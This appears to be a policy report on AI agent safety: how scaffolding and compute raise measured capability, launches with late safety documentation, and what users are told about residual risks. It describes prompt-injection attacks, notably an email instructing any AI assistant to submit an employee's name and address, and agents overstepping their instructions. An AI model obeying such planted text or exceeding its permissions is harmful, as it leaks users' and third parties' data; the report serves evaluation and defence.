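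## Experiments on how tools and scaffolding change capability

The software around a model affects how much it can do and how easily attackers can hijack it. A product may therefore cross a capability threshold that its model did not reach in tests, and the developer may leave out safeguards that the product needs. Researchers measure this effect by giving one model the same tasks several times and changing only its tools, scaffolding or the amount of computing it may use.

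### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organization that makes the test, reports the same 99.9% but also a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

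The harnesses differed mainly in what Astra could remember. In the standard harness, Astra carried its findings forward in notes it chose to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, used features OpenAI built for its own models. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized long conversations to fit in the model's working memory, which is called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
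|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, so the higher scores did not come from spending more on computing.

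OpenAI had found the cause in July, while investigating poor results from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced roughly one-sixth as much text.

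OpenAI argued that its settings were fairer because ChatGPT and Codex use them. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. The adapter's score is the better guide to a product that has this kind of memory.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a footnote mentions Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had left this out. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's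 7.8%.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize lists a best score of 97.7% for Fable, presumably with an adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

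Outside software can have a similar effect. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games, but the result suggests that companies other than a model's developer can greatly raise its score.

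A long hacking task, like a puzzle game, requires an agent to remember what it has tried. Products gain this kind of memory between model releases. When OpenAI launched Astra, it introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when its working memory fills up. OpenAI planned to turn the feature on by default within weeks. If the company tested Astra's dangerous capabilities without this feature, Codex may now be better at long tasks than those tests suggest.

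### Hacking tests with more computing time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the most informative experiments on computing time in an area that safety frameworks cover. Testers usually measure computing time in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and stop an attempt when it reaches a limit. The limit keeps costs down, but it can also stop a model that would have succeeded with more tokens.

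AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Both organizations gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets than usual on a selection of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

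Running an attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which many attackers could afford. AISI warned that a larger token budget could push a model across a capability threshold, giving the hypothetical example of a success rate that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. AISI said its samples were too small to measure exact success rates.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gains as time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14.

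Longer attacks gave similar results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, covers seven models and two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. The best attempt on the corporate network completed 22 of the 32 steps needed to compromise it, while the best on the industrial network completed only three of seven.

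These experiments are relevant to always-on agents, which may work for far longer than a test allows, and to settings such as GPT-5.4 Pro, where the developer sells extra computing on what is probably the same model.

More computing helps less in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared hacking with software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In the other four areas, they gave six models five attempts at each task in which the software told the model whether its answer was right, and five in which it did not. The models could use up to 30 million tokens and submit new answers repeatedly.

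Larger budgets helped a lot in mathematics and on the expert questions, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra time helps most when an agent can check its own work. A model giving medical advice gets no signal that its answer is right, whereas the hacking tests told models when they had succeeded. This was fairly realistic, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

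### Changing the scaffolding on office and coding tasks

Scaffolding can also determine how well a model uses the time it has. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The second had the model write a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Starace ran five models three times on each question with each scaffold, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

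Claude Opus 4.7 was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with a gap of 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions. This excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on hard questions than the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on scaffolding.

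The simple loop also had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gaps reflect both the tools and how each scaffold organized the work. The result is still useful because products often change both at once, but it does not show which change was responsible.

In software engineering, the gaps tend to be smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group's own scores for that test rose significantly in February 2026, when it improved its scaffolding and raised its token limits.

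Some apparent differences between harnesses are differences in speed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, studied Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Under the usual time limits, the gap between harnesses was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 30 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. With more time, the gap disappeared for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 could solve the tasks with the slower harnesses too, so a tester who allowed enough time could have used any of them to measure its ability.

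### When better scaffolding made little difference

Developers put a lot of work into coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, so people often expect these to beat the simpler scaffolds that testers use. METR, an organization that tests AI models, compared the two directly in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. Triframe, METR's own scaffold, generates several possible actions, rates them and carries out the best one.

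METR found no statistically significant difference between the scaffolds for either model. When it randomly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the model's estimated time horizon.

One likely reason is that METR's scaffolds already let the models do most of what the products allow. METR also noted that the products are designed for a person to check in on the work, while its test agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes offered further help when there was no user. These products may therefore improve a model's performance less in an unattended test than in ordinary use.

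METR's result supports OpenAI's argument for relying on a model's card, at least for products whose tools resemble the ones in the test. It does not prove that the scaffolds were equally good. METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex had some minor flaws, and METR thought that better prompts could raise scores moderately.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether more computing time helped ten leading models across many kinds of task. Longer runs stopped helping after a point. Making several attempts helped less than it could have, because the agents often could not tell which of their answers was right. This seems to contradict AISI's results, but the study left out compaction, which AISI used in its hacking tests. Longer runs are less useful if the agent can't keep track of what it has already done.

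Some evidence also suggests that scaffolding changes a model's safety behavior less than its ability. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with six models, four deployment set-ups and a sample of 62,808, which found only small effects on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. Scaffolding that includes its own safeguards can have a larger effect. In OpenAI's test of unwanted outcomes in computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when Auto-review checked its actions. GPT-6 Astra's rate, already much lower, fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

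### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of time or lacked a tool. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and better scaffolding might reveal more. In the earliest comparison Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

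OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says, just before the biology results, that "different forms of scaffolding could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". It also lists better prompts, further training and longer runs as ways to get more from the model. The same document says OpenAI tested at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". The two statements are compatible only if "upper bound" means capability at the highest reasoning setting available, which a new product could still exceed.

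A faulty test can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, although people had checked them carefully before release. Some tests rejected valid answers, and some tasks had too little memory for even the official solution to run reliably. After the researchers repaired the tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose three places in the ranking.

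Evaluators sometimes deliberately test models under conditions that lower their scores. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for some of its hacking tests because, without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. Like ARC Prize's standard harness, these conditions make models easier to compare, but a developer should not use the resulting scores to argue that a product is harmless.

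The lower-bound problem matters more for low ratings than for high ones. A developer that rates a model High can safely apply that rating to every product built on it, since the worst outcome is unnecessary caution. OpenAI did this when it reused Astra's ratings for dots. In cybersecurity, Astra was already at the framework's top level, so no scaffolding could have raised its rating. A rating below a threshold needs more evidence, because new tools could take a product past that threshold.

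That support is weakest in biology. We found no public experiment that kept a model fixed and changed only its tools or computing time on tests related to biological weapons. ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on questions where searching helped, but it was a new model as well as a new product. HealthBench is a poor substitute because answering a patient's question is quite different from planning laboratory work with search and design tools.

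### When a test of the model can cover a product

A capability test of the underlying model can replace a test of the product if the tested model had at least as much time as the product has, and tools and permissions at least as strong. Tools include memory, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Time includes tokens as well as hours, and permissions include access to the internet or a terminal. The tested model should also have refused few or no requests, like the "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent.

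The table applies this condition to several kinds of product on a model rated below a threshold.

| Product or change | Compared with the model's tests | Does the low rating still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on o3 | Weaker: no direct access to a terminal | Yes |
| A coding tool with another simple harness | Similar, if the tests allowed enough time | Probably |
| A "pro" setting with more computing | Stronger, unless the tests used as much | Only if scores had stopped rising |
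| Searchable notes for long tasks | Stronger, unless the tests included them | Needs a new test |
| A browser for a model tested without one | Stronger | Needs a new test |
| More confirmations for the user | Weaker | Yes |

Developers can test the model once with the strongest realistic set-up, then check that later products do not exceed it, rather than copying every product exactly. AISI suggests plotting the score against the computing budget to judge whether the set-up was strong enough. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the model has probably not reached its limit. If it has leveled off, a somewhat longer run is unlikely to reveal much more, though a new tool might.

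Unless the developer publishes the details of the test setup, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a restrictive test, or whether a product launched months later still falls within what the developer tested. The documentation would have to list the tools, token limits, time limits and number of attempts, and say how the scaffold handled memory. AISI found that some organizations report such limits, but the practice is not consistent.

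The condition applies only to capabilities, since rates of hijacking and mistakes depend on each product's own safeguards and permissions.

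## Launches with late or missing documentation, and what followed

A developer can run the right tests but launch a product before publishing the results, or launch it with a document about something else. The table compares five launches by OpenAI, Google and Meta.

| Product | Launch | What was new | Safety documents on launch day | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | Long web searches by an early version of o3 | None | Risk rating on February 3; system card on February 25 |
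| ChatGPT Atlas | October 21, 2025 | An agent in the user's own browser | July card for ChatGPT agent | Security chief's post on October 22; post about a security update on December 22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | More computing for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some separate results for the next Pro version on April 23 |
| Gemini Spark | Announced in May 2026 | An always-on agent | Card for Gemini 3.5 Flash | No card for Spark in Google's index by November 23 |
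| Muse | September 8, 2026 | An always-on agent | Posts on the agent's design; reports on Muse Spark | Clearer warnings to users in late September |

### Deep research

OpenAI first offered deep research to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month. OpenAI warned in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the product could invent facts, mistake rumors for authoritative information and sound too certain. The list of limitations left out prompt injection, although the product was built to read web pages written by strangers. OpenAI promised "even more rigorous testing" before a wider release.

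Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched deep research, Miles Brundage could not tell whether the company had done any red-teaming yet. Mowshowitz also objected that deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet documented, although it had published a card for the smaller o3-mini only two days earlier. Mowshowitz thought the launch went against the spirit of the commitments AI companies had made to governments to publish safety information about significant new models.

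The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note saying that it had tested the model, rated it Medium risk and would publish a card when Plus subscribers got access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's reasoning was that it had to test a model before any release, but had to publish safety information only when a new model reached Plus, Free or API users.

OpenAI published the card on February 25, as promised. Willison (2025) noted that Plus users were getting deep research the same day. In the card, OpenAI said it had used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks.

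A small first release limits how many people can misuse a product or suffer from its faults. It does less to protect each person who has access, because a hostile web page is as dangerous to a Pro subscriber as to anyone else. Pro subscribers used deep research for 23 days without the card's explanation that such a page could make the product reveal their data. By contrast, OpenAI published its test results for dots on the day it launched.

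### ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. ChatGPT agent could already browse, but in a remote browser. In Atlas, the agent could work in the user's own browser, on sites where the user was signed in, and with access to the browsing history.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI warned of the main danger, which was that hidden instructions in a page or email could lead the agent to steal data from websites. It said its safeguards would not stop every attack. It also listed new restrictions, such as preventing the agent from downloading files or running code in the browser. For its testing, OpenAI referred readers to the three-month-old ChatGPT agent card. The card's results were relevant to the agent's resistance to attack, but OpenAI had produced them before the agent worked inside Atlas.

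This was Willison's biggest complaint about the launch, and he wrote in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that OpenAI had "mostly punted that question" to the older card. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the day after the launch that OpenAI had red-teamed the agent extensively, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and built systems to detect and block attacks quickly. He still called prompt injection an unsolved problem, and recommended letting the agent use signed-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

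Willison welcomed the detail but doubted that the protections would be enough, since a determined attacker needs to find only one way through. Willison also tried "Watch Mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. On GitHub and a banking site, the agent carried on after Willison switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, but OpenAI had promoted the protection at launch and published no failure rate for it.

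Other users soon demonstrated attacks. Fortune described one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI announced a security update in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company had built an automated attacker and rewarded it for successful attacks on the browser agent. The attacker could test an attack in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before a final attempt. It found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that neither OpenAI's human red-teamers nor outside researchers had reported.

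OpenAI used these attacks to train a new version of the agent's model, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. The July card therefore no longer described the model in Atlas, and it did not describe the browser either. OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer Atlas had become. OpenAI has since retired Atlas.

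### GPT-5.4 Pro and the version after it

GPT-5.4 Pro differed from GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly in how much computing power it used, so OpenAI could argue that one card was enough for both. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that OpenAI itself treated Pro as something more by charging a much higher price for it, listing it as a separate model for developers and advertising its better scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Pro scored 89.3%, compared with 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

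The two were willing to bet that OpenAI had not tested Pro internally as thoroughly as Thinking, but they had no direct evidence. A commenter suggested a partial check that outsiders could run by asking the ordinary model the same question many times, then having a model choose the best answer. This would not reproduce OpenAI's scaffolding exactly, but it could show whether extra computation raised scores on dangerous tasks.

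Mahajan and the co-author also cited OpenAI's earlier decision to run separate biological tests on GPT-5's pro setting. They wrote that outsiders could not verify whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same tests or whether OpenAI had run them privately.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) was more explicit. It again treated the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro, but OpenAI said it had tested Pro separately where the extra computing could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

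| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in print | Below the experts' 80% | 81.67% |
| Professional hacking challenges | Nearly perfect | Not tested |

The biochemistry gain was well below the 30% increase between models that OpenAI had set as its threshold for further investigation. On practical knowledge, Pro narrowly passed an expert-set mark that GPT-5.5 had missed. OpenAI didn't run the hacking challenges on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already scored too high for them to show any improvement.

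These results support both sides. Pro scored differently on dangerous subjects, so readers of a card without Pro results would have underestimated it. But OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High in biology, and Pro's scores did not change that rating. The same was probably true of GPT-5.4 Pro, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High in biology and cybersecurity. The missing tests mainly left outsiders knowing less about how capable the system was, and it probably still had the safeguards for High models.

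### Muse's first weeks

Meta apparently published no card for Muse itself, but *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) came out on launch day and aimed to explain how the agent worked so that readers could judge how much to trust it.

Two weeks later, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a weakness that Meta knew about but had not yet fixed or commented on. By September 26, Meta was adding clearer safety warnings to Muse after an outside researcher reported a flaw that put sensitive personal data at risk (The News International, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure*, 2026).

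In October, new safety information about agents again came with a model release. Meta described more safeguards when it introduced its Muse Wonder models, which help agents remember details and work through complex tasks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*).

### Whether missing documents led to harm

None of these five cases shows that a missing document caused harm. In December 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI incidents, reviewed coverage of Atlas and classed the weakness as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. It did so because nobody had reported a specific harm (OECD, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025).

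The best-documented weakness is in deep research, and OpenAI had identified the risk in advance. In 2025 outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that looked like a routine message about a restructuring. It contained text stating that any AI assistant reading it was authorized to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing when a user asked deep research to go through the day's emails about new employees.

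The February 2025 card had warned that an attacker might use prompt injection to steal a user's data. It also said that deep research could not open web addresses it had made up itself, so an attacker could not have it hide a secret in one. But the card's published injection tests provided little evidence about data theft, because they covered only attempts to change the product's answers, such as by making it advertise a website. After OpenAI's safety training, at most one of the roughly 200 text attacks of each kind succeeded.

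At launch, deep research could read only the open web and files that users uploaded, so the email attack wasn't possible until OpenAI gave it access to email. Publishing the card three weeks earlier would not have helped, but testing again for data theft when OpenAI added email might have, if the testers had thought of a similar attack. OpenAI has since added a check that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

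An incident doesn't show that a document would have prevented it, because the developer would still have had to test for the right failure, find it, and then fix it or persuade users to avoid it. A card for the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, would not have revealed the problem. Documents may still help indirectly. Having to publish results can push a company to run tests it would otherwise skip, and outside researchers can check the published results.

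The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence that the documents were unnecessary. Someone whose data an agent leaks may never find out, and a person who misuses a more capable model has no reason to report it.

These cases also can't show how often companies launch products without adequate documents. Most are known because somebody complained or found a flaw. Famous products get most of this attention, and even their gaps can be found by luck. Mahajan and the co-author discovered that GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, also had no card only because they had accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology test on it instead of on GPT-5.2 Thinking. A comparison of Google's announcements with its card index turned up the Gemini Spark case in the table, and a wider search of that kind would probably find more. Launches with good documents, such as that of dots, rarely attract complaints,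 so a collection of complaints leaves them out.

To estimate how often documentation is late or missing, researchers would have to list every agent and major feature that a group of companies launched in a given period, then record which documents existed on each launch day and what they covered. Finding out whether documentation reduces harm would be harder still, because researchers would need incident records for both documented and undocumented products, and would have to adjust for how many people used each one, what it could access and how hard anyone had looked for flaws.

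## What users are told about remaining risks

Most people who use an agent never read its system card. They learn about its risks from launch pages, settings screens, help pages and the prompts that appear while the agent works. The table compares Anthropic's safety page for Claude in Chrome with two general OpenAI pages, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* and *Elevated Risk labels*.

| Notice | Risks named | Number given | What the user should do |
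|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome safety page | Hidden instructions; sensitive information in screenshots; regulated data, such as health records | Under 0.08% of test attacks succeed | Start with trusted sites; use a separate browser profile; stop the task if Claude behaves oddly |
| ChatGPT app permissions | Actions that expose information, affect other services or are hard to undo | None | Choose a permission level; check the app, account and action before approving |
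| "Elevated Risk" labels | Mainly prompt injection | None | Turn the feature on only if they understand the risks and are comfortable with them |

### Claude in Chrome and dots

Of the two companies, only Anthropic gives a number in these notices, and it also warns twice that the risk is not zero. The number, 0.08%, is the share of attacks that succeed, not the share of tasks that go wrong. Users can't calculate their own chance of losing data from it because they don't know how many hostile pages Claude will read for them.

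Anthropic's advice is specific but hard to follow in full. It tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown people, which would rule out most shops with customer reviews. It strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information, which includes almost any email inbox. It gives the same advice about work accounts with sensitive company data, although it sells the extension to businesses. Most users will ignore some of this, and Anthropic doesn't tell them which parts matter most. Businesses have the more practical option of having an administrator limit Claude to a list of approved sites.

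OpenAI's public description of dots puts more emphasis on control. *Introducing dots* calls them "built to handle everything" and has a section headed "You're always in control". According to *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT dots to Plus subscribers and let the dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from the security advice site Xcelcor, explains that once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI also warned that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Xcelcor recommends that users check, before approving a sign-in, which websites the dot may open, which password manager it uses,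 what it remembers, and whether OpenAI trains models on its work.

OpenAI's tests of dots point to more specific advice than a general assurance of control. Some of the remaining attacks relied on very permissive instructions, and dots overstepped more often after a long series of tasks, so users could give narrower instructions and restate the limits during long projects.

The information is also spread across several pages. OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists separate pages on getting started with a dot, dots' privacy and safety, the cloud browser, app permissions and approving purchases.

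### What each control asks of the user

With site and app permissions, the user decides in advance what an agent may do. For connected apps, OpenAI offers up to four levels, from the strictest, where ChatGPT asks before reading anything, to the loosest, where it can take any supported action without asking. The user has to set each permission only once, but must predict where the danger will come from. Trust in a site is a poor guide to that danger, because a stranger can email hidden instructions to an account the user trusts completely.

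Users can also loosen a permission during a task. One button on ChatGPT's approval prompt allows the current action and all future low-risk actions in the same account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button. A user who only wants to continue the task may therefore change how the agent behaves for months.

Confirmation prompts draw the user's attention just before the agent acts. They work best for purchases, because a buyer can check the item and the price in a few seconds. A sign-in is harder to judge because the user has to approve it before knowing everything the agent will do in the account.

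ChatGPT's approval prompt describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also shows what led the agent to propose that action. If a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to propose sharing a file, the user may see only a plausible request.

Mistral, a French AI company, relies heavily on user confirmations in its agent, Work. Its *Safety and approvals* says that Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral promises that "nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it". This protection depends on the user reading each request carefully, and a rule this broad can produce many requests.

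Watch mode requires the user to keep looking at the screen, so it doesn't suit dots or Muse, which are meant to work while the user is away. In Willison's trial of Atlas, watch mode failed to pause the agent. Even when it works, the user has to recognize an attack in time to stop it.

Activity logs let users check later what an agent did. Muse keeps one, and Mistral's Work also shows its plans and tool use as it goes. A log helps only if the user reads it while the damage can still be undone, and some of Operator's errors could not be undone.

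Automatic screening, now the default in Claude in Chrome's side panel, requires the least from the user. Anthropic still recommends reviewing Claude's proposed actions before approving them, but users who want to review every action have to switch to manual approval. If the screening model misses an attack, the user gets no prompt and has no particular reason to check what Claude is doing.

### How people respond to prompts

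OpenAI has published some evidence from its own employees' use of Codex. In the default mode, Codex had to ask before it acted outside its sandbox, often for something as ordinary as a network request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe three ways in which these interruptions can make users less safe:

- Users switch to "Full Access" mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing.
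- They write rules that allow too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.
- They approve commands without understanding them, because they are tired of reviewing or lack the expertise.

Trębacz and colleagues did not publish counts for any of these.

In one example, 720 of 10,000 actions by Codex needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have faced 720 prompts, about 99% of them for actions that Auto-review approved.

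A person who clicked "approve" every time would nearly always have been right, so they would have had little reason to keep reading. Security researchers call this loss of attention "habituation" and had seen it with browser warnings long before AI agents existed. Meta's executives gave the same reason for requiring fewer approvals in Muse.

The 99% figure is Auto-review's approval rate, not the rate at which people approve prompts. OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that its employees had already approved. If those employees had approved some requests carelessly, a high rate of agreement would mean only that Auto-review had approved them too.

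OpenAI also tested Auto-review on invented dangerous cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far on its own, and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. Human and automated red-teamers still found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues give no results for people on the same cases, so their work doesn't show whether Auto-review catches dangerous actions better or worse than a tired human.

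Another reason for caution is that OpenAI had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, since it was introducing Auto-review to replace most of them. Its employees also know more about code than most customers do, so ordinary users would probably find the commands harder to judge. But someone who sees two prompts a week while shopping may read them more carefully than a programmer who sees dozens a day.

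A more direct study would include a few dangerous actions among the confirmation prompts that ordinary users see and count how many the users refuse. The developer could do this safely, with the users' consent, by blocking the dangerous actions even if users approved them. The result would supply information missing from documents such as the Operator card, which reports how often the agent asked for confirmation but not how often users caught a mistake.

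### Who bears the risk

Under the heading "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including messages, purchases, changes to data and compliance with other websites' rules. That is reasonable when a user asks for something careless, but much harder to defend when an attacker hijacks the agent, because users can't inspect the safeguards and, as Anthropic itself warns, the malicious text may be invisible. Anthropic can test both the attacks and the safeguards, and it knows more than users do about which attacks still work.

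OpenAI excludes features labeled "Elevated Risk" from the standard warranties for its generally available services. It tells users to turn these features on only if they understand the additional risks. The page explaining the labels includes no test results, and few people could estimate the risks without them.

Warnings also do not protect people who never see them. An agent that reads an inbox also reads messages from colleagues, relatives and customers, who have not agreed to this and may not know about it. The email attack on deep research targeted an employee's name and address, which could belong to someone other than the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's screenshots may include other people's private information, but on this point it protects them only by advising the user.

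The person using the agent may not have decided to accept the risk. From November 18, 2026, OpenAI made dots available to eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opted out. Employees can still decline to create a dot, but their employer's customers cannot choose whether an employee's dot reads their messages.

Developers reply that people should be free to make their own choices about a useful but imperfect product. OpenAI writes that some users may be comfortable with the risks, and that it is important for them "to have the ability to decide". It also says that safeguards across the industry do not yet fully address prompt injection, so a customer cannot avoid the problem by choosing another company's agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the labels as a way to help users make informed choices.

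This is a reasonable argument for giving users control. Users know better than a developer which of their accounts are sensitive and how much a mistake would cost them. Strict rules can also backfire, as when Codex users turned off the sandbox to escape its prompts. But users need some idea of how large the risk is to make an informed choice. The "Elevated Risk" label marks a feature as risky without showing whether it is slightly or much riskier than another. OpenAI may remove the label once it considers the risks "reasonably mitigated", but the page doesn't define that threshold.

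Advice about specific situations is more useful than general warnings. In a post when Atlas launched, quoted in a 2025 commentary on the website mbgsec, OpenAI's security chief recommended using the agent in "logged out mode", without access to the user's accounts, unless a task required them. He said that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to review all the user's emails and do whatever is needed. Someone who knows nothing about prompt injection could follow this advice.

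Some controls also protect users who don't notice an attack as it happens. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that an attacker could use to take data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered it to organizations and has since extended it to personal accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. Users still have to know the setting exists and turn it on.

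A good notice would give a measured failure rate and something the user can do about it. OpenAI's September tests of dots contain enough information to write one, such as this invented example:

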